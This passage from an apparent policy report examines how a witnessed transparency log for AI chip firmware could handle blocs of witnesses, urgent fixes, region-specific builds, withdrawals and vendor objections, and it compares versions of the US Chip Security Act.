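Suppose that verifiers require seven countersignatures out of nine, and that four of the witnesses belong to a bloc of allied states. The bloc is one witness short of the five it needs for a split view. But if it stops signing, only five witnesses remain, and no new checkpoint can get seven countersignatures. Because witnesses sign a checkpoint for the whole log, the bloc can't block one NVIDIA release without blocking every other vendor's releases, including security fixes for its own machines. This gives the bloc a reason not to use its veto lightly, but the threat could still be useful in negotiations.

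Changing *k* doesn't solve the problem. To stop a bloc of four from creating a split view, 2*k* − 9 must be at least 5, so *k* must be at least 7. To stop the same bloc from stalling the log, the other five witnesses must be enough, so *k* can be at most 5. To prevent both attacks by any four witnesses, the states would need 13 witnesses and a requirement of nine countersignatures, and they would then have to agree on who got the 13 seats.

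Releases already in the log continue to pass during a stall, so it doesn't switch anything off. A stall does the most damage just after someone discloses a serious flaw. A bloc could wait for that moment and refuse to sign until it got a concession on something else.

States could avoid the veto by giving up the common rule. Each state would run a witness and tell its own verifiers and laboratories to accept only checkpoints signed by that witness. An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, so the state's verifiers and laboratories would see the same log whatever the other witnesses did. But an operator could show China one log and the United States another. Chinese laboratories would then have to read every entry themselves, since researchers elsewhere might never see the entry that affected China. Governments that already distrust each other's researchers might accept this.

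### Urgent fixes

The Trusted Computing Group believes that most software will always contain bugs, so the only effective strategy is a continuous cycle of releasing software, finding bugs and fixing them. A seven-day wait slows each round and can also help attackers. If the vendor publishes a repaired file on day 0, an attacker can compare it with the old one to find the flaw, and has a week to exploit it before the repaired version passes attestation.

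The vendor could log only the hash on day 0 and publish the file on day 7. This would give attackers less warning, but laboratories couldn't examine the file during the wait, so the wait would only give notice that a release was coming.

A second option is to let an urgent fix pass immediately if reviewers from two rival countries have approved it. The reviewers would have to be available at short notice, and the vendor would have to trust them with details of an unpatched flaw, which their governments might be tempted to exploit.

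Verifiers could also accept the fix immediately but only for 14 days, while laboratories examined it. That would keep data centres running, but a vendor under a secret order could label e90b, the build that copies encryption keys, as an urgent fix. The build could copy the keys within an hour, so exposing the release two weeks later would be too late to protect them.

A bank that worries mainly about criminals would probably accept temporary approval, because an unrepaired flaw is the greater danger. A government that worries about the vendor's home state might prefer to stop sensitive work until reviewers had seen the fix. The log would at least show how often each vendor used the fast route. A vendor that called two of 400 releases urgent would attract less suspicion than one that called 60 of 400 urgent.

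### Firmware for one customer or country

Export rules could make special builds more common. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which would add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, would let the Commerce Department require security mechanisms that differ by region and by company. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States. NVIDIA might therefore have a lawful reason to ship one build in the United States and several others abroad, and e90b would stand out less among them.

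Each special build needs its own log entry, stating which customers or countries it is for and how it differs from the general release. The verifier also has to check that a machine is running the build meant for its customer or country. Otherwise, the owner of an exported chip could install the American build, which might lack location tracking. The verifier would accept it, because its hash would be in the log and its manifest would be genuine.

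A vendor may not want competitors to know who its customers are. It could log a hash of the customer's name combined with a long random number, then give the number to the customer. The customer could recalculate the hash and confirm that the entry was for its machines. Everyone else would know only that a special build existed, but laboratories would still know which file to compare with the general release.

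Vendors could also make fewer special builds by shipping the same firmware everywhere and putting regional differences in a short configuration file that the chip measures separately. Reviewing a few settings for each country is much easier than reviewing a complete firmware image.

### Withdrawing a flawed version

Inclusion proofs don't expire, so somebody has to log a separate notice when a release becomes unsafe. To find these notices, the verifier has to get a recent checkpoint before each check and read all the entries added since it last read the log.

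The notice also needs a date that allows for the waiting period. Suppose version 5.1 has a serious flaw and the vendor logs the repaired version 5.2 on day 0. If the vendor withdrew version 5.1 the same day, no machine could pass until day 7. Setting the withdrawal for day 21 would give operators two weeks to install the fix, but it would also give a dishonest operator three weeks to exploit the old version, perhaps long enough to falsify a chip's location and move the chip to another country.

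It is harder to settle who should decide when to withdraw an approved version. The vendor usually understands the flaw best, but a withdrawal draws attention to its mistake and forces customers to update. Framework's delay in blocking its unsafe shells shows that vendors don't always act quickly. A regulator would have fewer commercial reasons to delay, but it could abuse the power. It could make every chip in one country fail attestation by withdrawing all the approved versions for those chips. If cloud services then refused to work with the chips, the withdrawal would act as a kill switch without any change to the chips themselves.

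Under one workable rule, the vendor would have a fixed time to withdraw a version with a serious flaw. If it didn't, two laboratories in different countries could withdraw the version together. Nobody could withdraw the last approved version for a chip until a replacement had passed its waiting period. Verifiers could still impose stricter rules on their own machines.

### Vendors' objections

Vendors could object that a log reveals trade secrets. Log entries show when a company releases firmware and which products it supports. This is a minor concern for NVIDIA, which already publishes a list of manifests, and a vendor could wait until a new product went on sale before logging its firmware. The firmware files are a more serious concern because they show competitors how some features work. But some accelerator firmware already comes with drivers that any customer can download, so competitors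 can study it.

The burden on vendors is a better objection, though the log itself costs little. Vendors would have to prepare entries, answer laboratories' questions and delay releases, and a mistake in one entry could make thousands of working machines fail attestation. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that a vendor could undergo one trusted audit that all cloud customers rely on, which would spread the expense. Vendors could also test a new policy for several months by recording failures without acting on them.

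Outsiders have difficulty judging claims about feasibility. Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA told him that chip tracking is feasible, but the company never put this in writing and didn't respond to a request to confirm it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A trial with a few real firmware releases would be better evidence about logging than statements like this.

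The third objection is that published firmware helps attackers. It does, especially just after a fix, but a capable attacker can often get the same file from a customer's machine. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue from decades of experience in cybersecurity that secure systems have to be built openly, so that more people can test and come to trust them. This argument is strongest when vendors fix flaws quickly. Publishing firmware for a chip its vendor no longer supports could leave the chip's owners worse off.

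### Customers, buyers and subsidies

Large customers could make complete logging a condition of their next big order, even without a law. Microsoft and Google already influenced vendors in this way when they helped set up OCP SAFE. Governments could put the same condition in their contracts for AI computers. But when accelerators are scarce, a customer that insists on new terms may lose its place in the queue.

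Ammann and Dalrymple doubt that the market will produce verification technology on its own. They compare AI to the used-car trade before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how far a car had travelled. Everyone would benefit from a trustworthy measure, but no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build one. They propose a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to fund new security hardware for AI chips, including a way to update its firmware safely. A log needs no new hardware, so a much smaller grant could probably pay for a trial.

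Governments could also offer vendors access to foreign markets. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise to exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop common standards for them. If the features included complete logging, a vendor would have a commercial reason to reveal its firmware. The offer would matter less to a vendor that expected to get its export licences anyway.

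### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act has supporters in both parties. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42–0 in its favour. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* reports that in early December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to attach the Act to the defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Congress still has to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects President Trump to sign almost anything included in the defence bill.

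The bill has become more flexible since it was introduced in Congress. The table compares the original, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), with Huizenga's amendment of June 2026. The final version may differ from both.

| | Original bill, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirements | 180 days | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | A mechanism that verifies its location | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether somebody has diverted it |
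| Methods listed | None by name | On-site audits, company attestations, location signals and others |
| Later studies must cover | Tamper prevention, checks on what the chip is computing, and ways to alter stolen chips | Tamper prevention |
| Limits | No equivalent | Doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or, for location checks, new hardware |

Neither text requires a vendor to publish firmware measurements or enter them in a log. In the amendment, "attestation" means a company's periodic statement that it can account for all its chips, not a report signed by a chip. A company could comply through audits and these statements without anyone checking the firmware. Location signals have to use "secure" software or firmware, but the amendment doesn't define "secure".

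The Commerce Department might be able to fill this gap through its regulations. The amendment would require it to consult firmware experts and recommend a set of mechanisms within 210 days, then propose rules within 270. Its final rule could require reports of attempts to falsify a chip's location. If the Act became law at the end of December 2026, vendors and researchers would have until about the end of July 2027 to argue for recommending a log. Under the amendment, the department would also consider looser export controls for chips with security mechanisms, much as CNAS proposed.

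The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because treaty inspectors could use it later. With the record and a firmware log, a regulator could check whether each chip was running a build meant for its country. The US government could also use the record to identify which machines to target, so foreign customers would have more reason to insist on independent witnesses.

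State AI laws add little because California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of large AI models, not chip designers. They mainly require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028. An auditor could ask which firmware a developer's accelerators run, but the chip vendor wouldn't have to answer.

An American mandate would cover chips exported from the United States, but not Huawei accelerators that stay in China. Beijing is also unlikely to accept a log controlled by the Commerce Department. In July 2026, it denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could still use the log without endorsing it. If the entries and files were public, Chinese laboratories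 could examine the firmware of the NVIDIA chips in their own data centres, and a Chinese witness could check that the operator never rewrote the entries those laboratories had read.
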